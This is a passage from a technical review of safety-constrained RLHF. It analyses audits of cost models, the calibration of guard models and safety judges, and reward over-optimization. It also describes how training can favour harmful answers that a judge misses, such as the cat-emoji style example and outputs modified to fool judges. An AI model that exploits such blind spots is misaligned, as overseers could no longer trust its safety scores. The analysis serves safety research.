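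The accuracy of safe/harmful verdicts dropped 11 points in the second round, when researchers began adding prompts written to attack the model. That may be because clear-cut cases had become rarer, though the training and test data both changed between rounds.

These accuracies combine missed harm with false alarms. Crowdworkers flagged only 2.45% of the third-round language model's responses as harmful, so a cost model that classified all of them as safe would be 97.55% accurate, which is higher than any figure in the table.

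### An audit on 1,000 prompts

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* trains its cost model on safe or unsafe labels rather than comparisons. The model is a version of LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small open chat model, fine-tuned on 2,500 labelled prompt-response pairs to output a probability of harm. A small team of annotators labelled the data and settled disagreements by discussion. One expert wrote and labelled about 2,280 of the 3,680 pairs in the full collection, which includes the test set. The labelling rule treats a response as unsafe if it contains information that could help someone do harm, regardless of the user's intent.

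For the audit, the team drew 1,000 prompts from its own test data and generated responses with both the Safe RLHF and the CS-RLHF language models. Human experts judged the responses, and both cost models scored every one. The published verdicts cover only the responses that a cost model accepted, so the last column below is a range calculated from the published counts. The calculation assumes that a response received the same human verdict whichever cost model had accepted it.

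| Responses from | Cost model | Accepted | Humans judged unsafe | Unsafe share of accepted | Share of all unsafe responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 | 8.5% | 3–11% |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 72 | 9.2% | At least 25% |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 | 5.7% | 8–23% |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 56 | 6.2% | At least 35% |

About 9% of the Safe RLHF responses that each cost model accepts are harmful, although one model accepts only an eighth as many as the other. A much stricter filter would normally be expected to have a lower percentage. However, the Safe RLHF cost model accepted only 94 responses, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 16%, and the models' true percentages could differ substantially.

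The bound on true harm from the previous section depends on missed harm as a share of *all* responses. The Safe RLHF cost model missed 8 harmful responses in 1,000, and the CS-RLHF cost model missed 72. The Safe RLHF cost model was stricter, but it accepted only 86 safe responses, while humans judged 714 of the responses accepted by the CS-RLHF cost model to be safe, so it must have rejected at least 628 safe ones.

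The lower limits in the last column are the most worrying result for a tail guarantee. The CS-RLHF cost model flagged 214 of the Safe RLHF responses and accepted 72 harmful ones. If all 214 were harmful, it missed 72 of 286 harmful responses, or a quarter. If some of the 214 were false alarms, it missed a larger share.

The paper reports about 92% alignment with human judgement in the audit. This appears to be the share of responses accepted by the CS-RLHF cost model that humans judged safe (1,556 of 1,684), not the rate of agreement across all responses. The paper also claims that the model is about eight times more efficient at identifying *unsafe* responses, but this figure matches the ratio of *safe* responses accepted, 714 to 86.

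The CS-RLHF team tested its own cost model against a rival's, using its own prompts and experts. If those experts applied the rule that the team's model had learned, they would tend to agree with it more often than outsiders would. That bias should lead the team to undercount the model's misses, so the 72 missed responses are stronger evidence than the comparison with the rival.

### The same cost models on the Safe RLHF labels

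The team also published a comparison that covers every verdict. They retrained the CS-RLHF cost model on the Safe RLHF training data and tested both cost models on 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, using the dataset's own labels.

| Cost model | Unsafe responses missed | Safe responses flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 0 of 534 | 422 of 466 | 57.8% |
| CS-RLHF, retrained | 8 of 534 | 22 of 466 | 97.0% |

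The 57.8% accuracy is hard to reconcile with the 84.5% to 95.6% that Dai and colleagues measured on their own test data, which casts doubt on the apparent large advantage of training a classifier on labels alone rather than on labels and comparisons together. Their plots also show most of the third-round model's responses below 0 on the unified cost model, and Peng and colleagues found that a cost model accepted 91% of Safe RLHF's answers in their tests, compared with 9% in the CS-RLHF audit.

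A misplaced cut-off could explain many of the 422 false alarms. Safe RLHF costs are unbounded, with the cut-off at 0, yet the CS-RLHF paper lists them as figures such as 0.80 and 0.70, next to probabilities from its own model. If the team converted the scores and set the cut-off too low, the cost model would flag nearly everything and miss nothing, which matches the table. Differences between versions of the cost model could also contribute. Until someone repeats the test with the original scores, the false alarms are weak evidence about the Bradley-Terry loss.

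However, Dai and colleagues' experiments also give evidence that comparisons help. Training a language model against the output of a pure safety classifier improved its harmlessness significantly less than training it against their cost model, which learns from both comparisons and safe/unsafe labels. Comparisons contain information about severity that the labels leave out, and training may need that information even if it makes the boundary between safe and unsafe less accurate.

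The CS-RLHF cost model missed 1.5% of the unsafe responses in the Safe RLHF test data but at least 25% of those in the audit. The tests are not directly comparable, because they used versions of the cost model trained on different data, and different people labelled the responses. Still, one would expect a cost model to miss more unsafe responses when they come from safety-trained language models, because safety training removes many of the blatantly harmful answers and the harmful ones that remain are harder to recognise.

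### XSTest and false alarms

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* attributes the Safe RLHF cost model's false alarms to alarming words. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. The language model replies that picking a lock without a tool isn't realistic and suggests calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model scores this 0.80, which the paper counts as unsafe, and the paper's own CS-RLHF cost model scores it 0.05.

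To test this more widely, the team used XSTest, a public benchmark with 250 benign prompts that contain alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. The score is a weighted average:

$$0.7\times\frac{\text{correct non-refusals}}{250}+0.3\times\frac{\text{correct refusals}}{200}$$

| Judge | Score on Safe RLHF responses | Score on CS-RLHF responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF cost model | 0.07 | 0.32 |
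| CS-RLHF cost model | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Humans | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The Safe RLHF cost model's low scores are consistent with the claim that it flags too many harmless responses, although a misplaced cut-off would also lower its scores. However, the benchmark seems unable to detect missed harm. For the Safe RLHF responses, the cost model that flags almost everything is credited with only 14 correct refusals out of 200. It should have scored close to 200 if flagging a response to a harmful prompt counted as correct. The count therefore appears to be the number of refusals that the cost model *accepted* as safe, so a cost model that accepted everything would get a perfect score of 1.

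On this reading, the CS-RLHF cost model's higher count of correct refusals is a bad sign. Humans counted 179 among the Safe RLHF responses to harmful prompts and the cost model counted 187, so it must have classified as correct refusals at least 8 of the 21 responses that humans did not.

### Guard models and safety judges

Many developers screen a deployed system's prompts and responses with classifiers called guard models, and score responses in evaluations with safety judges. Both do much the same job as a cost model, and researchers have tested them more widely.

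*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) examines nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. If a classifier is calibrated, then, for example, 30% of the responses to which it gives a harm probability of 0.3 are harmful. The guard models tended to be overconfident, and their calibration was considerably worse under jailbreak attacks. They also had trouble with outputs from different response models. A language model after safety training is in effect a new response model, so calibration measured before training may no longer hold.

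The study finds that temperature scaling helps calibrate the classifier's probabilities. This method divides every log-odds score by the same positive constant, chosen on labelled data, which makes an overconfident classifier less extreme. But the division never changes the sign of a score, so with the cut-off at a probability of 0.5 the classifier still accepts and flags the same responses and misses the same harm.

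*Know Thy Judge* (2025) measures missed harm separately from false alarms, which is necessary for bounding true harm. It tests four open safety judges (the HarmBench classifier, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and LLaMA Guard 3) on 300 examples from JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreak tests, with the dataset's safe/unsafe labels as ground truth. The researchers then change the style of the examples, or modify the outputs to fool the judge, and measure both error rates again. This design can show whether a judge's miss rate depends on wording that has nothing to do with harm, but the sample is too small to certify a very low miss rate. Even if all 300 examples were harmful and a judge caught every one, its true miss rate could be as high as 1% at 95% confidence.

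*Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports a small check of one of these judges, WildGuard, against humans. Both rated the responses of four trained language models to 200 JailbreakBench prompts. For the three less safe models, WildGuard rated more responses harmful than humans did, by three or four percentage points. For the safest model, WildGuard flagged 13 responses as harmful and humans flagged 17. WildGuard therefore missed at least four of those 17, or 24%. It could have missed far more, because some of its 13 may have been false alarms.

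Agreement with humans also depends on which humans are asked and how they define harm. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 LLM judges, some general-purpose and others built for safety, changed their verdicts when given new information about the situation or a different definition of safety. The judges could use new information, but were unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or definition conflicted with the standard of safety they already applied.

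One of the CS-RLHF examples shows how much the definition of "unsafe" can matter. A user asks how citizens in a dystopian story could smuggle information past surveillance, and the language model suggests secret codes, messages hidden in art, private networks and the Tor browser. The annotators labelled the response unsafe, as their rule about potentially useful information requires, and the CS-RLHF cost model gave it a score of 0.994. A fiction publisher would probably call it harmless. If Alloula and colleagues are right, giving a judge the publisher's definition may not change its verdict, so a developer would need to audit the judge again under the definition the guarantee uses.

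### Accuracy and calibration when harm is rare

Test sets usually contain many harmful examples, because a few are not enough to estimate how often a cost model misses harm. More than half of the examples in the Safe RLHF test data were unsafe, whereas a trained language model might produce only 1% harmful responses. If the retrained CS-RLHF cost model kept its test error rates on a sample of 10,000 such responses, it would catch about 98 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag about 467 harmless ones. The measured harm rate would be 5.7%, so the language model would fail a chance constraint with $\alpha=5\%$ even though its true rate was 1%.

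Errors in the human labels become more important too. Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of responses at random, half of what the 90% agreement rule in Safe RLHF would tolerate. Among 10,000 responses of which 100 are truly harmful, they would label 590 as harmful, 495 of them wrongly. A perfect cost model would then appear to miss 84% of the harm. Statistical corrections for imperfect judges exist, but they need a good estimate of how often the judges are wrong.

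Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, has a related problem. It groups responses by score and averages the gap between the scores and the observed frequency of harm. Suppose 99% of responses have a score near 0.001, but 1.1% of those responses are harmful. This group adds only about 0.01 to the calibration error, which looks excellent, even though harm is eleven times as common as the scores imply.

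Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can miss every harmful response. If 2% of responses are harmful, a classifier that scores every response 0.02 is perfectly calibrated. No score exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so a chance constraint on the score would pass with a measured violation rate of zero.

For CVaR, a calibrated score errs in a known direction. Calibration means that the learned cost $C$ equals the average true harm $C^*$ among responses with that score. For any number $\nu$, the positive part of an average is never more than the average of the positive parts, so

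$$\max(C-\nu,0)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[\max(C^*-\nu,0)\mid C\big]$$

Averaging over all responses and inserting the result into the minimization formula for CVaR gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C)\ \le\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C^*)$$

A perfectly calibrated score can therefore understate tail risk but never overstate it, whereas for a safety guarantee to hold, any error must overstate it. In the constant-score example, the learned CVaR is 0.02 at every level, but the true CVaR at level 0.98 is 1.

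The mean of a calibrated score, in contrast, equals the true harm rate. If every response is either harmful or harmless, the true CVaR follows from that rate, as in the previous section. A developer with calibrated scores would do better to average them and calculate CVaR from the average than to apply CVaR to the scores directly. But the scores would have to be calibrated for the trained language model's own responses to the prompts that users send, and in the tests of guard models, calibration deteriorated under jailbreak attacks.

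## Experiments on training against a learned score

As an earlier example showed, a cost model's error rate can change during training simply because the language model's answers change. Training can also favour answers that the cost model misjudges, because it uses the cost model's score to select answers. Harmful answers that the cost model accepts are not penalised, so they can become more common.

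### Choosing among accepted answers

Suppose 10% of a model's responses are harmful, and a classifier misses 5% of those and raises no false alarms. Out of 1,000 responses, it rejects 95 and accepts 905, of which 5 (0.55%) are harmful. This rate is far lower than in the audits in the previous section.

Suppose the developer generates $n$ accepted responses and keeps the one with the highest helpfulness reward. If the missed harmful answers also earn the highest reward, the developer keeps a harmful answer whenever at least one is among the candidates, which happens with probability $1-(1-0.0055)^n$. The last column gives the KL divergence from the original accepted answers, using the standard formula $\log n-(n-1)/n$.

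| Candidates | Chance that the chosen answer is harmful | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55% | 0 |
| 10 | 5.4% | 1.40 |
| 50 | 24% | 2.93 |
| 200 | 67% | 4.30 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 5.91 |

Every candidate has already passed the classifier, so it flags no violations in any row. A chance constraint on the learned score would therefore hold even with $\alpha=0$.

The result depends heavily on how reward is assumed to relate to harm. If they are unrelated, the chance that the selected answer is harmful stays at 0.55% however many candidates there are. In an intermediate case, suppose rewards follow a normal distribution and missed harmful answers average one standard deviation higher than the rest. The best of 200 is then harmful about 5.5% of the time, ten times the original share. Some such link is likely for dangerous requests, since annotators who rank helpfulness separately from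 harm tend to rank a complete answer above a refusal.

### Proxy and gold reward models

Measuring this effect directly would require people to judge answers from many stages of many training runs. To avoid that expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ selection or by reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

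The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The second peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and its predictions held when they tested it up to $n=60{,}000$. With larger proxies, $\beta$ was smaller and the curve declined later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

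Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers that no longer resemble the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent normal noise of the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy score from selection is real, so more selection always helps.

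Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the amount of preference data matters. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, with 0.6 to 4 billion, learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts they selected among up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold score reached. In their theory, which treats answer quality as normally distributed, the gain over the starting model is at most

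$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of answer quality and $p$ the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The measured peaks followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, although for the smallest proxy $\log M$ fitted about as well. Either way, more data buys little. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

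Both studies measure an average gold score, so stopping at the peak of a gold curve does not necessarily keep tail risk low. The gold scores also come from models, and neither study checked the results with human judges.

### When errors have heavy tails

The usual defence against over-optimization is the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the one whose answers the annotators saw. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that how well this penalty works depends on how often the score is very far off. They write the learned reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

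Their construction raises the probability of a score above some large $t$ to $c/t$ and leaves everything else nearly unchanged. The average score then rises by about $c$ or more. The KL cost is roughly

$$\frac ct\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}$$

For a heavy tail, the KL divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. Suppose the probability of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, and take $c=10$ and $t=1{,}000{,}000$. The model gives a vastly overrated answer once in 100,000 times, which raises its average score by 15 with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, the same shift raises the average by 10, and the KL divergence is about 10 nats. When the errors are heavy-tailed and true utility is not, a model can therefore reach any average score while remaining about as useful as the original model.

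This result matters mainly for safety limits on the mean cost. If one answer in 100,000 has a learned cost of −1,000,000, it lowers the average by 10 and can offset harmful scores on nearly all the others, which is the most extreme form of safety compensation. This doesn't work on chance and CVaR constraints, because they don't depend on how low the low scores are. It also doesn't work when the cost is a probability between 0 and 1, and Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded or light-tailed rewards for the same reason.

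They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. A search for token sequences with very high scores found only modest scores, and using the best sequences 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence for a gain of less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, but it found no sign that current reward models have this problem.

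Light-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are also independent of true utility. In that case, the paper proves that weakening the KL penalty lets true utility grow without limit. Gao's gold scores still fell, and Kwa and his co-authors think this happened because error and utility depended on each other. They always do in a harm classifier, because if true harm is 0 or 1 and the score lies between 0 and 1, the classifier can underestimate harm only on harmful answers. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to missed harm.

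### Low average error and a bad policy

In a post about their ICML 2025 paper, Lukas Fluri and five co-authors summarised when a low average error in the learned reward guarantees a good policy. They measure a policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe if *every* reward model whose average error on it is below $\varepsilon$ leads to a policy with regret below $L$.

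Any distribution that gives every answer some probability is safe for a small enough $\varepsilon$, but the required $\varepsilon$ is proportional to the probability of the rarest answer. For single-step training such as RLHF, if the rarest answer has probability one in a billion and $L=0.1$, the average error must be below about $7\times10^{-11}$ of the reward's range to meet this condition. The condition is provably within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the best possible.

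The guarantee fails for a realistic error. In the proof, a bad policy's answers make up less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the data. A reward model can give those answers the top score, be exactly right everywhere else, and still have an average error below $\varepsilon$. Optimizing against this reward model then produces the bad policy. The post's example is a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests but gives harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space, a style that annotators will hardly ever have seen.

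More varied data doesn't necessarily help. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and there are 100 such styles with no answers in common, at least one makes up 1% of the data or less, so no data distribution is safe. A further theorem covers RLHF with a KL penalty. It requires that the reference model give every answer a nonzero probability and that for each prompt at least one bad answer be sufficiently unlikely. Both conditions are plausible for language models.

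The same construction works on a cost model that wrongly accepts one rare harmful style. A policy that answers only in that style meets even the strictest per-prompt bound on the learned cost. The theorems don't establish how likely this is, because a single bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, even if ordinary training would almost never produce that model. Fluri and his co-authors acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case.

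### How a constraint differs from a reward

The experiments of Gao and of Aouad maximize one learned score. Constrained training uses two, a helpfulness reward and a cost. It always pushes the reward up, but it pushes the cost down less strongly once the policy meets the cost limit.

Consider three possible answers to a dangerous request, with made-up scores. Safe RLHF favours the answer with the highest $r-\lambda\hat c$.

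| Answer | Reward $r$ | Learned cost $\hat c$ | Value at λ = 2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | −4 | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Harmful, flagged | 5 | +3 | −1 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Harmful, missed | 5 | −1 | 7 | 6 | 5.2 |

At $\lambda=2$ the refusal scores higher because its cost is much lower. Below $\lambda=1.33$ the harmful answer that the cost model missed scores higher. If the policy then always gives that answer, the average cost is −1, which is within a limit of 0. The algorithm therefore keeps lowering $\lambda$, and the policy has no incentive to return to refusing.

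RePO penalizes only positive costs, which removes the refusal's advantage. Both the refusal and the missed harmful answer count as safe, so the harmful answer is preferred at any $\lambda$ because its reward is 5 and the refusal's is 1. Preventing safety compensation in this way means that very low costs no longer favour a clearly safe answer over a borderline one. Peng and colleagues' results don't suggest that this is a serious drawback in practice, since GPT-4 judged more of RePO's answers safe than Safe RLHF's.

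A constraint also has an advantage here. Training a policy only to minimize the learned cost would keep pushing it toward answers with lower scores, and some of those scores would be wrong. With a constraint, this pressure fades once the policy meets the limit.

### A safety judge as the reward

Few experiments so far have trained against a safety classifier while tracking an independent measure of harm. The most informative is *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), which trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on harmful prompts. The reward was $1-p_{\text{harm}}$, where $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the probability that a response is harmful, as estimated by the commercial judge Jev. Two other judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, scored the answers throughout training but did not influence it.

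Before training, Jev was tested on 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. It passed 30 of them as safe with a confidence of at least 0.93. It made no false alarms at that confidence, so all its confident errors were the kind that loosens a safety bound.

The researchers then tracked two quantities during training. The first, the amount of passed harm, is the share of all answers to harmful prompts that a reference judge labels harmful and Jev confidently passes. The second is the share of the remaining harmful answers that Jev passes. The first can fall while the second rises. For example, if harmful answers fall from 100 per 1,000 to 10, and the ones Jev passes fall from 11 to 5, the first quantity drops by about half but the second rises from 11% to 50%.

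Lee and colleagues found roughly this pattern. In all 11 runs with the probability reward, the amount of harm that Jev missed, as measured by Qwen3Guard, fell between the first 50 steps and the second half of training, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. But in most runs the share of harm that Jev missed rose, because training removed the harm that Jev caught faster than the harm it missed. Safety improved overall. In a version with an added helpfulness reward on harmless prompts, the success rate of HarmBench attacks against Llama fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%.

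The result changed when the reward was based on a yes-or-no verdict instead of the probability, with a reward of 1 if $p_{\text{harm}}$ was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The amount of passed harm rose significantly in both Llama runs. A likely reason is that a harmful answer with a score of 0.05 and a refusal with a score of 0.001 now get the same reward, so training no longer favors the refusal.

This finding is the most relevant to tail guarantees, because the average yes-or-no reward is one minus the share of answers over the threshold. Maximizing that reward therefore minimizes the quantity that a chance constraint limits. The experiment covers only one language model and two training seeds, which is too few to establish a general result. It also gave no reward for helpful answers to harmful prompts, whereas Safe RLHF does, so constrained training could push the model harder toward harmful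 answers that the judge misses.

The reference judges also make mistakes. Two annotators labelled 200 answers from the end of training, and the paper reports that 13.3% of the "flagged passes" were harmful. This appears to refer to answers that Jev passed and Qwen3Guard flagged. If so, most of Qwen3Guard's flags on those answers were false alarms. The trend over time could still be right, but the absolute amounts would be too high. The choice of reference judge can also affect the conclusion. In one of two runs that used the open classifier WildGuard as the reward, passed harm rose significantly as measured by gpt-oss-120b.

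### Models graded by their own cost model

Most papers on constrained training measure harm only in the finished model, often with the same cost model used to train it. In the HC-RLHF experiments, that cost model rated 97% to 99% of answers safe for all three language models. These ratings show that training achieved what it optimized, but they would be just as high if the policy had learned to give harmful answers that the cost model accepts.

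GPT-4, which Chittepu and colleagues used as an outside judge of harmlessness, preferred HC-RLHF's answer on 46% of prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29%. The 53-point gap between 99% and 46% doesn't measure how much the cost model overstated safety, because the 99% is the share of answers that fell below a fixed cut-off, while the 46% is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's answer to Safe RLHF's. Two models that never give a harmful answer could still split 46 to 29 on tone, and so could two models that are often harmful.

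In this comparison, an outside judge's ratings lean the same way as the cost model's. The lean was weaker on a second set of about 83 prompts in eight safety-related categories, where HC-RLHF won 28% of the comparisons, tied 55% and lost 17%. With so few prompts, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The helpfulness scores also suggest that the reward model used in training somewhat favors the model trained on it. For the LLaMA model, this reward model scored HC-RLHF's answer higher in 70% of cases where both answers counted as safe, while GPT-4 rated it higher in 55%, with 15% ties. Differences in the prompts and in the treatment of ties could account for much of this gap.

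To measure how much the cost model overstates safety, the outside judge would have to rate each of the same answers individually. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar design for models that handle images and text. A large judge model that plays no part in training labels each answer individually. The paper then separately examines the cases where the training reward rates the new answer above the old one, because exploitation of the reward would show up there.

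### Limits on KL divergence

A KL limit does bound how common missed harm can become, but the bound is weak at practical values. If a share $p$ of the original model's accepted answers is harmful, raising that share to $q$ requires a KL divergence of at least

$$q\log\frac qp+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

In the selection example, where $p$ is 0.55%, a share of 67% requires only 2.9 nats. Guaranteeing a share below 5% would require a KL limit of about 0.07 nats. Choosing the better of two answers already uses 0.19 nats, so a limit that tight would rule out almost any useful training. KL limits also usually apply to the average over prompts, so a policy can use all of the allowed divergence on the few prompts where harm raises the score most.

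Gao and his co-authors compared runs with and without a KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, the penalized runs had a higher proxy score but the same gold score, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds, the penalty can prevent damage only if someone knows when to stop, which requires an independent measure of quality. Aouad and colleagues propose letting the KL budget grow with $\log(pM)$, but $p$ is hard to know for real prompts, and their rule is aimed at the best average, not at limiting tail risk.

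### Ensembles and pessimistic costs

Another remedy is to train several cost models and use the highest score, or to add a margin where they disagree. Aouad and colleagues list several studies in which ensembles or pessimistic scores reduced over-optimization. In the title of one of these studies, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) write that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

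An ensemble reduces missed harm more when its members miss different harmful answers. In the selection example, adding a second classifier that also misses 5% of harm, independently of the first, would reduce the chance of a harmful best-of-200 answer from 67% to 5%. If the second classifier instead misses half of the harmful answers the first misses, the chance falls only to 43%.

The available data are closer to the second case. Of the 30 harmful responses that Jev confidently passed, Llama-Guard-3 confidently passed 15 and WildGuard 16. If the errors were independent, Llama-Guard-3 would have confidently passed about 3. Stronger judges did no better on answers from the trained models. Lee and colleagues showed several general-purpose language models, including frontier ones, the ten confident misses that their annotators had confirmed as harmful, and no model caught more than one. Ten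 answers is a small sample, but a judge that catches a quarter of such answers would miss all ten only about 6% of the time.

Disagreement between classifiers can't reveal harm that they all miss. For the same reason, sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge has limited value. Raising Jev's confidence threshold to 0.99 reduced the share of harmful responses that bypassed the second judge from 11.2% to 1.9%, but it sent 63% of all responses to that judge, which may miss many of the same harmful responses that Jev does.

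The pessimistic margin in HC-RLHF accounts for an unlucky sample of prompts, not for errors in the cost model's scores. If the cost model gives a harmful answer a score of −10, that answer still counts as evidence of safety. A method that was pessimistic about the scores themselves would optimize against an opponent that picks the worst cost function from a set of plausible ones. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for such problems and prove that it converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the objective. Ordinary constrained training is a special case in which the opponent chooses only the multiplier $\lambda$. To protect against missed harm, the set would have to include cost functions that score the missed answers as harmful, and a developer who doesn't know which answers those are may leave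 those functions out. The paper's language-model experiment checks that the algorithm converges.

### Labelling fresh outputs

Safe RLHF's answer to over-optimization is to collect new human labels on the latest model's outputs, retrain the cost model and start another round. Gao and colleagues work out what this could achieve if their reinforcement-learning curve applied afresh in each round. Splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds changes the final gold score to

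$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

The gain from the extra rounds is $\beta d\log k$. At the distance where a single round would have lost all its gains, three rounds would reach about three times the highest score one round can reach. This result is calculated rather than measured. It assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round and that distances add up, and Gao and his co-authors say that both assumptions need testing.

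Fresh labels are most useful when training has exploited an error heavily. In the earlier example, 1,000 accepted answers contain five or six harmful ones before selection and about 670 after best-of-200 selection, so labeling a few dozen would expose the problem. The milder pattern in most of Lee's runs is harder to detect with fresh labels, because missed harm became rarer overall and a random sample would contain less of it.

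The three rounds of Safe RLHF are the main practical evidence, and crowdworkers found far fewer harmful answers at the end than at the start. But no comparison run kept the first cost model for the same number of training steps, so the benefit of relabelling was not measured. The last round's labels were also collected before its training, so any error that the final policy learned to exploit can show up only in labels collected afterwards.

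## Tests on prompts outside the training distribution

A CVaR limit covers prompts that become somewhat more common than in the training distribution $D$, but it gives no protection on prompts that $D$ never contained. Researchers have to test how a model behaves on those. The mildest tests use harmful requests that are new to the model but that nobody wrote to defeat it. Others use a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. In the most demanding tests, researchers pay people to break a particular system and let them adjust their attacks as they see its answers. A model that does well on a fixed set may still fail against these attackers, because they discard every prompt that fails and keep the ones that work.

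### RAD on HarmBench

RAD, the method that requires a minimum improvement over a reference model, lets a developer choose which costs count most. Chittepu and colleagues trained seven versions of it on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, each weighting the costs differently. They also trained Safe RLHF with the same reward and cost models. RAD had to improve on the reference model by 10 points, and Safe RLHF had to reach a mean cost of −10. These targets are about equally strict because the reference model's mean cost was close to 0. Every run used three random seeds.

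The first test used held-out prompts from BeaverTails, the public dataset that had supplied the training comparisons, and the training cost model judged the answers. It rated 97% of the CVaR version's answers safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the reference model. The second test used HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests that played no part in training or model selection. GPT-4o-mini compared two models' answers to each prompt and picked the less harmful one or called a tie.

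| RAD weighting | Weight on the highest cost (average = 1) | Safe on BeaverTails | Win / tie / loss against Safe RLHF on HarmBench | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 92% ± 5 | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8% | −1.8 ± 3 |
| Wang | 1.4 | 96% ± 0 | 24.7 / 49.7 / 25.5% | −0.8 ± 9 |
| Linear | 2 | 94% ± 3 | 34.2 / 37.0 / 28.9% | +5.3 ± 15 |
| Power | 3 | 96% ± 1 | 30.4 / 48.9 / 20.7% | +9.7 ± 5 |
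| Exponential | 3.2 | 96% ± 1 | 28.0 / 52.2 / 19.9% | +8.1 ± 6 |
| VaR | Peaks near the 90th percentile | 88% ± 10 | 39.6 / 28.6 / 31.8% | +7.8 ± 11 |
| CVaR | 10 | 97% ± 0 | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9% | +3.7 ± 14 |

The second column is calculated from the published formulas and settings. The last column is wins minus losses. Because wins, ties and losses must add up to 100%, the spread of this difference across seeds can be calculated from their published spreads.

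On BeaverTails, five of the seven versions beat Safe RLHF, while the uniform and VaR versions fell short of it. The CVaR version, which puts all the weight on the worst tenth of cases, shows the effect of a tail constraint most clearly. Its weighted tail cost was well below Safe RLHF's, but its average cost was slightly higher because it fell about 8% less from the reference model's level. Its answers also received lower helpfulness scores from the reward model than Safe RLHF's did. The linear and VaR versions did no better than Safe RLHF even on the parts of the cost distribution that they were trained to improve.

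The HarmBench results are much less clear. The CVaR version leads Safe RLHF by 3.7 points, but the spread across seeds is about 14. With three runs, a lead has to be about 2.5 times its spread to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The power version comes closest, with a lead of about twice its spread, but with seven versions, one could easily do this well by chance.

Chittepu and colleagues conclude that putting more weight on the tail makes a model more robust to a change in prompts. The table fits this claim, since every version of RAD leads Safe RLHF except the two with the least tail weight. But comparisons with Safe RLHF also reflect a difference in training algorithm, because RAD uses REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, while Safe RLHF uses PPO.

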